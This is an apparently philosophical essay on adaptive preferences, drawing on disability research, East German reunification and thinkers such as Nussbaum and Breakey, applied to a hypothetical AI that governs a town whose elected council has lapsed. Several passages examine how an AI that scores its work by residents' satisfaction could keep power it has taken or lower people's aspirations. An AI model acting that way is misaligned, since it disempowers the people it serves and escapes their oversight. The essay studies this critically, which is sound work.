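Psychologists have studied adaptation to disability for longer than adaptation to poverty, and readers often exaggerate their findings. For *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents, 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, which was above the midpoint and higher than many people would have guessed, but clearly below the comparison group's 3.82. Many later writers still cite the study as evidence that paralysed people are as happy as everyone else. Brickman and colleagues also had no ratings from before the accidents, so they could not measure how far anyone had recovered.

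Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger gave the puzzle a name in *The Disability Paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. It is a paradox only for someone who expected them to be miserable. Many of the people in the interviews talked about having found a balance in their lives or a new sense of purpose, which sounds less like sour grapes than like Elster's learning or character planning. (Philosophers dispute whether a disability makes a life worse in the first place.)

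Surveys that followed people from before they became disabled are less encouraging. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used a German and a British panel, which included 679 and 272 people who became disabled, and found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction with little recovery. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee also used the British panel, and estimated that people regained about half of the life satisfaction they had lost after a moderate disability and about a third after a severe one. The two studies disagree about how much people recover, but neither found that people with lasting disabilities generally return to their earlier life satisfaction.

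All of these studies rely on people's overall judgments of their lives, so some of the recovery could come from a change in how people use the scale. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues instead asked people about their mood in the moment. They gave handheld computers to 49 patients on dialysis for kidney failure and 49 healthy people of similar age and background, and for a week the computers prompted them at random times to record their mood. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to feel much worse. The patients may still have had a different idea of what a good mood is, but dozens of reports about the present moment are harder to explain away than one overall judgment.

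Patients who felt well could still want to be cured. Researchers can test for this by asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest in full health. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues asked such questions of people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, and of people whose colostomies surgeons had since reversed. The two groups reported about the same quality of life. Yet the current patients were willing to give up some of their remaining life to be rid of the colostomy, and the former patients would have given up more to avoid going back to one.

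This is some of the best evidence that people can be content with their situation and still want it to change. An AI that measured only the patients' contentment would see nothing to gain from operating on them, but the patients thought they would benefit. In the town, the AI could similarly ask residents what they would give up to have a council, such as a bus route or a few pounds a month. Someone who says she is perfectly satisfied might still be willing to give something up for a vote. The former patients' answers are harder to interpret. They have lived with and without a colostomy, which makes their answers valuable, but as the paper's title suggests, they may remember the colostomy as worse than it was.

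### Do people defend a system that disadvantages them?

People feel the losses of poverty and disability every day. They may get used to a lack of power more easily, and Sen thought they often did. He argued that severe inequalities within families often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", who come to accept the arrangement as legitimate and so help to maintain it. A lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Sen expected these attitudes to change when women took paid work or when politicians took up the subject.

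Psychologists have turned a similar idea into a testable theory, system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. It holds that people are motivated to see the social arrangements they live under as fair. One version predicts that the disadvantaged may sometimes defend the system *more* strongly than the people who benefit from it, because believing that one suffers under an unjust system is painful, and most painful for those who suffer most. The reasoning is close to Elster's and also draws on Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance.

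In 2003, Jost and colleagues reported support for this prediction from five studies of American survey data. For example, low-income respondents were more willing than others to limit the right of citizens and the press to criticize the government, and more likely to say that large pay differences are needed to make people work hard. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials more than higher-income Latinos did.

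Larger tests did not support this. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), Mark Brandt combined decades of American surveys with the World Values Survey, about 150,000 respondents in all. He compared how much people trusted their governments and other institutions by income, education, social class, race and gender. Most of the differences were close to zero, and where there was a clear difference, the advantaged more often had more trust. In a 2017 paper, Luca Caricati examined attitudes to income differences in 36 countries and also found that people of higher status were more inclined to see the differences as legitimate.

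So people with less power are not generally the keenest defenders of the system that keeps them in that position. But Sen said only that deprived people often accept an unequal order, not that they accept it more than everyone else does. If poor people trust their government about as much as rich people do, although it does less for them, some of them may well have adapted. They may also have a different idea of what a government should do, or reasonably think that theirs is better than the alternatives. Questions about trust cannot separate these possibilities, and they reveal very little about what people want, since a resident of the town can trust the AI completely and still want a vote.

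### East Germans after forty years

East Germany is perhaps the closest historical parallel to the town. For about forty years, its citizens could not choose who governed them. In elections they could approve a single list of candidates, which regularly received around 99% of the vote in official results. The authorities falsified some of these results, and many people approved the list because refusing would have drawn attention to them. Nussbaum makes a related point about women in oppressive surroundings, who often say one thing in front of those with power over them and something very different to people they trust. Outwardly, these women look just like people who have adapted.

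In March 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germany held its first free parliamentary election. About 93% of the electorate voted, although hardly anyone under sixty had voted in a competitive election before. Forty years without power had not made them indifferent to voting.

The comparison should make the AI more cautious about the nine in ten, but it is far from exact. Many East Germans could see on West German television how people lived a few miles away, and they had plenty to complain about, from shortages to the secret police. The town's residents have no such grievances, and perhaps no neighbouring town with a council for comparison. They have less reason to hide their opinions, since the AI has threatened nobody, but they are still giving their answers to the party that governs them.

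Other attitudes changed more slowly. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used the German panel to compare what East and West Germans wanted from the state after reunification. In 1997 and 2002, the survey asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are old, ill or out of work, with answers ranging from only the state to only private forces. East Germans wanted the state to do considerably more, even after allowing for differences in income and other circumstances that might give them more to gain from it. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under the regime longest. The gap narrowed between the two surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take about twenty to forty years to close completely. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to older people dying and younger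 ones growing up, and the rest to people changing their minds.

Elster left open how quickly adapted preferences respond to new options. If the German estimate is any guide, a survey taken a year or two after the town reopened its council would mostly measure attitudes formed before the reopening. But East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did, because that was what they were used to, and they had not had to persuade themselves that something out of reach was worthless. The study is therefore better evidence of how long a regime's influence on people's wants can last than of sour grapes. It also relies on stated political opinions, so some of the gap could arise because East and West Germans understood the same words differently. For example, "mostly the state" may suggest something else to a person who grew up with state factories and state housing.

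East Germans whose views moved towards those of West Germans after reunification may have learned from experience that the new institutions worked better, or they may have adapted a second time. West Germans had formed their own views under those same institutions, so the change doesn't show that East Germans were recovering the preferences they would have had all along. The AI would face the same difficulty if it reopened the council and asked people again in thirty years. A large majority might by then favour keeping it, but people who have grown used to a council may be no better placed to judge than people used to doing without one.

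## When does a preference shaped by constraint still deserve respect?

If life with a council would shape the residents' wants about as much as life without one has, the AI cannot dismiss a want merely because circumstances shaped it, since it would then have to dismiss nearly every want anyone has. Several philosophers think the literature treats adaptation as a bigger problem than it is. Some defend adapting as ordinary good sense, and others doubt that it happened in the best-known examples.

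### Giving up on the opera

Nussbaum's objection that Elster's account takes in too much starts from childhood ambitions. She herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to be basketball stars or to fly like birds. Nearly all of them find out that they can't and stop wanting to, and Nussbaum thinks they are probably better off for it. Yet their wants changed in just the way that troubled Elster. They adjusted to a limit without planning to, and they were never free to do otherwise. (She allows for the odd exception. Muggsy Bogues, at five foot three, was a key player for the Charlotte Hornets.)

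Elster has a partial answer. His fox stops wanting the grapes and also comes to think badly of them, whereas someone who gives up singing may still love opera. But she has presumably decided that a singer's life is not for her, and it is hard to say how far her opinion of that life must fall before it counts as sour grapes.

Nussbaum distinguishes the disappointed singer from the feudal peasant who never hoped for equality by what each went without. People have a right to political equality but not to an operatic career. Elster therefore needs a theory of which goods are central, and he doesn't supply one. This criticism is fair, but people can still disagree about which goods are central. Those who see a vote for the town council as optional, like a part in an opera, will interpret the residents' "no" differently from those who see it as a basic entitlement, like clean water.

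Hugh Breakey defends adaptation more fully in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). Stoics and Epicureans both taught that it is unwise to keep wanting what one is unlikely to get. Breakey calls it Hellenistic adaptation when a person notices, at least dimly, that a desire is unlikely to be satisfied and gives it up. This can be as deliberate as a Stoic's training or as casual as burning an old lover's photographs. It requires no false belief. On Breakey's reading, the fox goes wrong by concluding that the grapes are sour without any evidence of how they taste.

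Breakey mainly argues that people are happier without hopeless wants. Such wants lead to disappointment, and to anxiety about things that depend on luck. Some are unpleasant just to have, like an itch, and they compete with wants that a person could satisfy. He also borrows an argument from the Stoic Epictetus, that whoever can grant or refuse what a person wants is that person's master, so people who want nothing that depends on others are free.

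That last argument doesn't fit the town well. A resident who wants nothing from the AI has escaped one kind of dependence, but the AI still decides where her bus goes. Epictetus's advice is useful to people who cannot change who rules them, but when the ruler recommends it, it starts to look like Berlin's example of the ruler who frees his subjects by conditioning them to want less. If the retired councillor has accepted losing her seat, she has reason to be glad, and the AI shouldn't make her miserable about it again. But her acceptance doesn't show that she lost nothing.

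Breakey accepts that people can adapt badly when they misjudge their situation. Epictetus described girls of fourteen who see that men value them only for pleasure, and so pin their hopes on their looks. They are adapting, but to an incomplete picture of how they might be happy. Breakey also observes that people with no control over anything tend not to adapt at all. They fall into learned helplessness, in which they stop trying but stay unhappy. He takes this as a hint that people cannot shed the need for some control over their lives. The town's residents run their own homes and friendships, so their good cheer is compatible with his suggestion, which leaves open whether the need extends to public decisions.

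A preference can deserve respect even if it began in coercion. In Breakey's example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and anyone who stopped her from playing would harm her. Breakey draws here on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who holds that an adaptive preference is rational as long as the person would endorse it if she examined it. Amy can keep her love of tennis autonomously even though she did not acquire it that way.

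Under Bruckner's test, the AI could remind the retired councillor of what she thought when the council closed and ask whether she stands by what she thinks now, without having to establish how her preference formed. But the test depends on how well people reflect. Some people will endorse inconsistent preferences after thinking them over, and requiring them to know everything relevant would disqualify everyone. The thirty-year-old nurse could reflect carefully on having no vote and find nothing wrong, because she would be thinking with the ideas she grew up with. The test protects Amy well against people who would take away her racket because of her parents, but it is less likely to uncover a mistake that someone can't see because of her whole upbringing.

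### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. He concludes that theorists who revise their views of welfare or justice to deal with adaptation are mistaken. He takes no stand on whether the examples are troubling.

One argument that adaptation is not what makes a preference troubling compares people who want the same thing but came to want it differently. Suppose two women both accept that their husbands beat them. One hoped for better and gave up after ten years. The other could always have left, but believed a preacher who taught that husbands have this right. If the first woman's acceptance is a poor reason for the police to stay away, so is the second's, although only the first woman adapted. Now take two contented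 accountants, one who chose the work after failing a string of auditions and one who has always liked figures. Neither preference is troubling, although the first accountant adapted. So adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a preference troubling, and whatever is wrong in the bad cases must be something else, such as the violence or the fear.

Elster could reject the first pair. If the second woman formed her view freely, he might say that it has a standing the other woman's lacks, even if people dislike it. The argument is therefore more persuasive to people who already judge preferences partly by their content.

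A better reply is that adaptation can make a preference poor evidence of how good someone's circumstances are. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. If a resident would have come to feel content under almost any government, good or bad, the AI can learn very little about this one from her contentment, even if there is nothing wrong with her being content. Dorsey could accept this and still point out that politeness or fear can make an answer just as uninformative. The fault would then be that the answer doesn't respond to the facts, and adaptation would be only one cause.

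That seems right. The AI only needs to check whether residents' answers change with how well it governs, not which residents have adapted. The neighbour who was annoyed about the swimming pool is evidently still responding to something.

In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari answers Dorsey by arguing that the adapting itself can involve a mistake, because people sometimes change what they mean by the reasons for their new preference. The retired councillor might have done this if she has always valued "having a say". She used to mean a vote that could defeat a proposal. She now means that the AI answers her letters, but believes she is applying the same standard. The AI could point this out without telling her what to value. Dorsey need not concede much, since people can slide between two meanings without having adapted to anything. But losing something is a strong motive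 for shifting meanings, so the AI would be sensible to look for this mistake among people who have lost something.

Dorsey had taken adaptation more seriously in an earlier book chapter, *Adaptive preferences* (2012), which separates shallow adaptive preferences from deep ones. He argued that the two pose very different problems for a theory that defines a decent minimum by the projects people value. In the town, the neighbour still values having a say and merely expects not to get one, so if he has adapted, it is only shallowly. If the nurse has adapted, the adaptation is much deeper, and the AI may have no older value to appeal to.

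### Making the best of bad options

Breakey also objects that many of the famous examples involve no changed preference. He argues that Vasanti had instead become resigned, which can happen through learned helplessness or the belief that one's own wants do not count. If he is right, a reformer should challenge that belief rather than try to change what she wants. Following the philosopher Harriet Baber, he thinks that even a utilitarian can do this, by counting Vasanti's wish for the violence to stop and ignoring her belief that the wish is unimportant. This account fits Vasanti better than it fits the malnourished women whom Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh, who apparently saw nothing wrong with their conditions and so had nothing to be resigned about.

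The philosopher Uma Narayan made a similar point about veiling in *Minds of Their Own* (2002). She discussed women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil when they go out. Narayan thought most of them were "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase she took from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. They complained that the veil was uncomfortable and that seclusion had deprived them of schooling, but they also valued the propriety and social standing that came with it, and they knew what refusing would do to their reputations. They had to accept or refuse the practice as a whole, and a woman could accept it while disliking much of it. Narayan thought few of them fit either of the ways outsiders tend to imagine such women, as prisoners whom men force to comply or as dupes who have accepted the men's values completely.

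The AI is also asking the residents about a bundle. A new council would bring a vote on the swimming pool, but also long meetings, party quarrels and probably worse accounts. Someone who turns all that down might still accept the vote if it came without the meetings. Narayan's argument gives the AI a reason to respect the bargain as a competent adult's choice, but no reason to think the terms are fair.

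Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women and development, worries that outsiders mistake trade-offs for distorted values. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports how Khader applies this worry to the Bengali widows who rarely complained of ill health. When food is short and likely to stay short, a widow who feeds her children first may be rational. She may care more about them than about herself, or she may expect them to look after her when she is old. An outsider who sees only a hungry woman giving away food may wrongly conclude that she doesn't value eating.

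Khader's explanation may be true of the way many of the widows lived, but it explains their giving better than their survey answers. Only 2.5% of them described their health as ill or indifferent, against nearly half of the widowers. A mother who knowingly goes hungry can still tell an interviewer that she feels ill, so something else may account for what the widows said.

Begon uses the widows to separate two criticisms that the word "adaptive" conflates. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, so that she would be better off if she wanted something else and got it. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A hostage who has grown fond of her captor and doesn't want to be freed has a preference that is both. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he isn't entitled to the grapes. The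 preference of the widow who sensibly puts her children first is only justice adaptive, because it serves her interests as things stand, but it would be absurd to conclude from it that widows are entitled to less food or medicine than widowers.

Breakey, on the other side of the debate, reaches nearly the same conclusion. He thinks an adapted preference gives a woman good reason to accept or refuse what happens to *her*, but is not a good basis for distributing resources or opportunities. Where law and custom keep women out of paid work, a woman may reasonably decide that she doesn't want a job. If she also believes that jobs would be wrong for her daughters whatever the law allowed, she is reasoning like the fox. Nussbaum describes a Pakistani woman, Hamida Khala, who avoided this mistake. She regretted having given up the veil, but when campaigners asked her to help make it compulsory for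 all women, she vehemently opposed them.

In the town, the two kinds of decision are hard to separate. A resident who says she doesn't want the council back is answering for herself, and her preference may be an excellent guide to how she wants to spend her evenings. But her answer also helps keep the council closed to the one in ten who want it, and to children too young to be asked.

### Disabled people's testimony

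Many disabled people rate their lives well, and some would not choose to be without their disability, so whether to call a preference adaptive is an especially sore point for them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that capability theorists cannot take such people at their word. If bodily health and the use of the senses are central goods, a disabled person seems to lack some of them. The theorists must then treat her preference for the life she has as a preference for something worse, and they will attribute it to coping.

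Begon also sees a danger of circularity here. Nussbaum wants her list of central capabilities to win the agreement of people whose preferences are reliable. But if rejecting something on the list counts as evidence that a person's preferences are unreliable, the only people left to consult are those who already agree with the list.

Barnes proposed looking instead at what shaped the preference. Sex and sexuality are intrinsic features of a person, and a gay man who is glad to be gay has not adapted to a misfortune, even if other people's prejudice makes his life harder. Barnes counts disability among these features. Preferences become suspect when a social wrong has shaped them, as with the hostage or the abused wife. By this standard, the AI would need to know whether the town's loss of its council was a wrong. The councillors gave up their powers willingly, one at a time, so it is not obvious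 that anyone wronged the residents, although the residents' children had no part in the decision.

Begon thinks Barnes is right about most disabled people but wrong about why. On Begon's view, deafness need not deprive anyone of a central capability. Deaf people miss out on education and work largely because hearing people have arranged both to suit themselves, and deaf people mostly demand that this change, not that someone compensate them for the lack of music. Using one's senses also doesn't have to mean using all five. A deaf and blind writer whom Barnes quotes describes a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because they take away something central however a society organises itself. If someone in constant pain came to believe that freedom from pain is inessential to a good life, Begon would not remove it from the list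 of central capabilities on that person's word. But she would not call the person irrational either, and she suspects that very few people believe this.

By her own test, people's rejection of a central opportunity counts as evidence about what everyone is owed only if they have had that opportunity. This makes the reasoning less circular but doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to draft a list of central opportunities before anyone can tell who has lacked one.

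Begon intends her distinction to avoid insulting people, and in matters of food or medicine it probably does. It works less well when what people lack is a political voice. The AI would have to tell the nurse that her preference is rational and may serve her interests, but has no bearing on whether people are entitled to govern themselves. She might reasonably ask who decided that, because the AI would be deciding for her whose views count, and self-government exists in large part to let people decide that themselves.

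### Nehru's country house

Critics press the same complaint harder when the people diagnosing adaptation are rich foreigners and the people they diagnose are poor. Empires, after all, have often claimed to know what their subjects needed better than the subjects did. Nussbaum describes her critics as asking what right feminists have to march into a region with its own traditions and tell women there what to desire.

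Her reply is that some of the sharpest accounts of adaptation have come from the colonized. Jawaharlal Nehru, who became India's first prime minister, wrote one of them in a British prison. The British, he wrote, treated India as an enormous country house in which they had the good rooms and Indians had the kitchen and the servants' hall. He was surprised only that most Indians accepted the arrangement as natural and hoped at most to be promoted upstairs, one at a time. "The slave began to think as a slave," he concluded, and he considered this a greater British triumph than any victory in war or diplomacy. He thought the search for independence began with recognizing it.

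Nussbaum opens her chapter with another insider, the narrator of Rabindranath Tagore's story *Letter from a Wife*. The wife tells her husband in the letter that, at the time, she rarely thought of the filthy women's quarters of his house as a deprivation. She is describing her own adaptation after it has ended.

These examples show that the idea of adaptation is not inherently colonial, but they give less support to outsiders applying it. Nehru wrote that "we, or most of us" had accepted British rule. His schooling at Harrow and Cambridge set him well apart from most of the people he was describing, but he was one of them, would live with the consequences if he was wrong, and had to persuade them. Tagore's wife was describing her own past and didn't need to persuade anyone. A visiting philosopher who says the same of a brick-kiln worker has to give people some other reason to listen.

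The AI is an outsider in the town and can never speak as one of its residents. Its position is better than a colonial official's in one respect. Officials who decided that Indians did not know their own good usually had a reason to stay in charge, whereas an AI that finds that the residents have adapted their preferences to their situation has a reason to hand power back. It would be more convenient for the AI to conclude that everyone is happy as they are. But it could also conclude that the residents have adapted so thoroughly that they are not yet fit to run a council, and British officials said much the same about India for decades.

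### Sorting the cases

In all these disputes, knowing that a preference is adaptive helps little in deciding whether to respect it. It matters more whether the person lacked the option altogether or could have had it only by giving up a lot, since her choice in the second case at least shows what she cares about. It also matters whether people need the good whatever else they want, how much she knew about living otherwise, and who gains from her contentment.

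| Case | Was the option missing or costly? | Is the good central or optional? | Did the person know of alternatives? | Who gains from the contentment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who gave up hope of singing opera | Missing, for want of talent | Optional | Yes | The adult |
| Pirzada woman who veils | Costly | Disputed | Yes | The woman, in social standing, and the men of her family |
| Vasanti during her marriage | Very costly | Central | Partly, but she did not see herself as having rights | Her husband |
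| Widow who feeds her children first | Missing, if there is too little food for all | Central | Probably | Her children, and perhaps the widow later |
| Deaf person content without music | Missing | Optional, for Begon | Not from experience, if deaf from birth | The deaf person |
| Deaf person who no longer cares about having a job | Missing, because of how others organise work | Central, for Begon | Mostly from other people's lives | Employers who need change nothing |
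| Indians in Nehru's country house | Missing for nearly all | Central | Some did | The British |

Two of the columns have much the same entry for every resident of the town. People disagree about whether governing one's town is a central good, and the AI gains from everyone's contentment, at least in the sense that it keeps its freedom to act. The AI's gain doesn't prove that the residents' contentment is false, since they may gain too, in quiet evenings and good roads. But the AI also words the question and counts the answers, so it is badly placed to be the only judge of that contentment.

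The residents differ more in what they know and in what they have had to give up. The councillor's former colleague, who compared the budgets, has lived under both arrangements and can say what would change his mind, so there is very little reason to discount him. The retired councillor knows just as much, but she turned against the council after she lost it, and Begon's test gives conflicting results for her. Her rejection should count because she has experienced the opportunity she rejects, but the fact that she formed this preference after losing it should weigh against her rejection. Bruckner's test is more helpful here. If the AI shows her the angry letters she wrote in the year the council closed, and she still thinks she is better off gardening, it has no good reason to overrule her about her own life.

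The neighbour who wants a say about the swimming pool is an easier case, because the AI has misread his preference. Counting him as one of the nine in ten is the same kind of mistake as saying that Vasanti preferred to stay.

That leaves the nurse, who has never had the option of voting and has hardly thought about it. Breakey would say she has done well not to spend her life pining for a vote, and he may be right about her life so far. But the singer gave up opera because of her voice, which nobody could change, whereas the nurse has no vote because of an arrangement that the AI says it could end within a month. Her contentment is a sensible response to that arrangement while it lasts, so it is a weak reason for the AI to keep the arrangement.

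## Does deferring to what disempowered people now want honour them or ratify their losses?

The nurse's contentment may be a weak reason to keep the council closed, but an AI that simply defers to the residents needs no reason beyond the nine in ten who say no. The worry about this comes down to a short argument:

1. An AI that is kind to people on their own terms gives them what they want.
2. What people want is what they want now, not what they used to want or might come to want.
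3. People who have been without power for long enough mostly do not want it back.
4. An AI that gives people what they now want will not return power that they do not want back.
5. So an AI that is kind to people on their own terms will leave the loss in place.

The conclusion doesn't imply that leaving the loss in place would be bad for anyone, so a critic of deference has to add that the residents are worse off without a council even though they don't miss it. A defender of kindness on people's own terms can therefore reject one of the first four steps, or accept the conclusion and deny that it is a problem.

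### A town that looks better off than before

The argument becomes more troubling if the AI judges its work by how satisfied people are. Suppose it scores the residents' influence over the town's affairs from 0 to 100, and measures their satisfaction as the influence they have divided by the influence they aspire to. Before the council closed, they had 80 and aspired to 100. The closure cut their influence to 30, which they get from writing letters and answering surveys. Over the years, the influence they aspired to fell to 32.

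| | Influence residents have | Influence they aspire to | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the council closed | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Just after | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Once aspirations have fallen | 30 | 32 | 0.94 |
| If the council and the old aspirations both came back | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |

The AI now rates the residents as better off than they were before they lost anything, although they have recovered none of their influence. The closure took away 62.5% of that influence, so their satisfaction returns to its old level once their aspirations have also fallen by 62.5%, to 37.5. The AI would count any fall below that as an improvement, even one that stopped short of 32.

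The AI's reason to give the council back also fades. Just after the closure, restoring it would have raised satisfaction from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50. Forty years later, if 1 counts as full satisfaction, no reform can add more than about 0.06, an eighth as much. And if having a council again revived the old aspirations, satisfaction would drop from 0.94 to 0.80, so the AI would count the restoration as a harm. It could reach this result without any wish to hold on to power. (An AI that lowered people's aspirations itself could raise the score faster still, which is a separate danger.)

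The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that immediately replaces a person's desires at no cost. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a version in which someone with a spouse, friends and a love of philosophy and mountain biking could lose all these attachments and care only about learning more about the world. If only the ratio mattered, she should take the pill whenever the new desires would be easier to satisfy. Most people would hesitate, because they care about their spouse and friends, not about having just any satisfied desire. But she can at least refuse the pill while she still has her old desires, whereas the residents' aspirations sank gradually and nobody offered them a choice.

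One limitation of the model is that it measures satisfaction, whereas an AI that defers acts on preferences. Like the colostomy patients, a resident whose satisfaction is 0.94 might still want a change, and an AI would find this out if it asked her whether she would prefer to have a council. The model also assumes that people adapt almost completely, but the evidence from Germans who fell into poverty gives little reason to expect this. If aspirations had stopped falling at 60, satisfaction would be 0.50, and the AI could see that something was missing.

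The model also doesn't distinguish between reasons for wanting less. The councillor's former colleague, who compared the budgets, may aspire to less influence because he learned that the AI spends money better, and his higher score may reflect a real improvement. The residents may have gained more from good roads and doctors than they lost in influence, but the model includes only influence. The average can also hide differences between residents. If the one in ten who want the council still aspire to 100, an average aspiration of 32 means that everyone else aspires to about 24. Most residents then have more influence than they want, while the rest are as dissatisfied as they were on the day the council closed.

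### Are people's own terms the same as their wants?

The argument begins by equating people's own terms with their wants, and several writers on AI reject that. Gabriel gives three reasons not to align an AI with the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people live, and an AI that automatically counted these could restrict those people's freedom. Finally, preferences adapt, as Sen argues, and Gabriel adds that people with few opportunities may mistakenly believe they are entitled to nothing better. An AI that responded only to their preferences would act on "heavily compromised" data that reflects past discrimination. Gabriel therefore considers preferences a poor guide both to what people really want and to what they deserve.

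The residents all lost the same vote, so discrimination is not the problem in the town. Gabriel's point about other people's lives does apply, because the "no" of nine in ten residents is partly a preference about how the other one in ten may live. A "yes" would be too, since a council would bind people who never asked for it. Gabriel also observes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people have faced. Hardly anyone under fifty-eight has had the chance to vote for a council or to stay at home on polling day, so the AI cannot learn from their behaviour which they would do.

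One remedy is to follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Gabriel thinks this would remove many mistakes, but it requires the AI to filter the preferences it observes, and a fully informed person can still want something harmful. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* identifies a further risk. Theorists who base well-being on desires sometimes deal with adaptation by setting stricter tests for which desires count, and a policymaker may then feel free to override more of people's actual desires.

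*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as basic, arguing that people construct them from their values and reasons. It proposes holding an AI to standards suited to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows for certain what a person wants. It would respect the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and let those values grow and change. When a choice is hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

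Following people's values gives the AI more to work with than following their wants. The retired councillor may not want the council back but still believe that people who have to live with a decision should have a part in making it. If so, the AI can point out the tension while still treating her on her own terms, and the argument's first step is false as it stands. But the AI can do this only for people who hold such a value. If the nurse's values formed in a town where nobody governed anything, following them may lead to the same closed council as following her wants.

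Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that people's preferences become better informed when they learn or reason, but not when they adapt to an oppressive environment. They add that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones. They propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate the standards it should meet. But the town's residents would be negotiating forty years after the loss, and they might well agree that a good AI should spare them a council.

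### Do former selves get a veto?

The argument also assumes that only present wants count. The retired councillor wanted a council for much of her adult life, and it may seem arbitrary for the AI to ignore those years just because it is asking now. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI aligned to a snapshot of changing preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

But counting people's past wants when deciding what they should do now leads to odd results. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) takes an example from Richard Brandt. A six-year-old boy decides that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty, he does not want to, and hardly anyone thinks the boy's wish gives him a reason to ride it. Derek Parfit strongly wanted to be a poet when he was young, and doubted that this gave him any reason to write poems once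 he had stopped wanting to. If past wants still gave people reasons to act, people would have to make sacrifices for things they no longer cared about, and keep a record of how long they had cared about each one.

Franklin-Hall explains why a helper should normally go by a person's present values, even if the helper preferred her old ones. Values are beliefs about what is worthwhile, and people revise them over time. A helper who weighs her old view against her new one, as if they belonged to two different people, ignores the fact that she revised the old one. This holds even if the helper thinks the person's judgment has got worse.

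Franklin-Hall makes an exception for people who can no longer understand what they used to value. Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, walks half-dressed around the common areas of his care home and does not seem to mind, though he used to think privacy essential to a dignified life. He lost his grasp of that value to the disease rather than revising it, so on Franklin-Hall's view it still bears on what is good for him, alongside the things he cares about now. The exception doesn't cover someone who lets an ideal fade because she is busy with other things. Her present view stands as long as she can still think about the ideal and say why she gave it up.

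By this test, the retired councillor's present view also has authority, even if it began as sour grapes. She can still understand what the meetings meant to her, and it makes sense to ask her why they no longer do, which strongly supports deference. But Franklin-Hall is asking what is good for a person, not how to govern a town, and he leaves aside whether a person's values must be free from manipulation and oppressive socialization to have this authority. Critics of adaptive preferences think these influences are the problem. His account gives the AI good reason not to treat the councillor like Mr. Amato, but it does not show that forty years without a vote left her judgment unaffected.

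There may be no single answer to whether she is worse off. Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good for her from another. In her last year of office, the councillor might have been appalled to learn that she would stop caring, but now that she spends those evenings in her garden, she may be right to be glad that she did. If both judgements are right, the AI can't settle the matter by asking which one belongs to the real councillor, though it can only help her as she is now.

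### Wanting power back, and wanting other things

Whether people mostly stop wanting power they have lost is an empirical question, and the East Germans who turned out to vote in 1990 are a reason not to assume that they do. There is more recent evidence that people approve of at least some exchanges that could weaken their control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified real conversations with AI models by their potential to disempower the user. In every category examined, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the rated conversations with moderate or severe potential than of rated conversations overall. Potential for disempowerment is not actual loss, and liking one conversation is very different from giving up a vote. Still, an AI that looked only at approval would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

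*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people becoming "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and predicts that their lives would lose any coherent subjective meaning. If so, they would probably notice and some would say so, and an AI that deferred to them would have to respond. The town is a harder case because its residents still have friendships, work and gardens that mean a great deal to them.

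People want more than one thing, which complicates the remaining step, that an AI which follows people's wants won't return power they don't want. The neighbour doesn't ask for a council, but he does want a say in what happens to the swimming pool, and an AI that deferred to him properly would give him that say. Some of the nine in ten might also object if the AI sold the town hall or withdrew its offer, because they like knowing they could have a council even if they don't want one now. If the AI asks only whether they want the council back, it will leave more of the loss in place than deference requires.

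### The case for deference

If the council were restored, the current residents would have to sit through its meetings and live with its mistakes. Most of the people who wanted a council have died or changed their minds. Christiano's kind helper does not replace weak creatures with others it would like better. An AI that serves the residents as they would have been if they had kept their council comes uncomfortably close to doing that, because it puts the interests of hypothetical people ahead of those of the actual residents.

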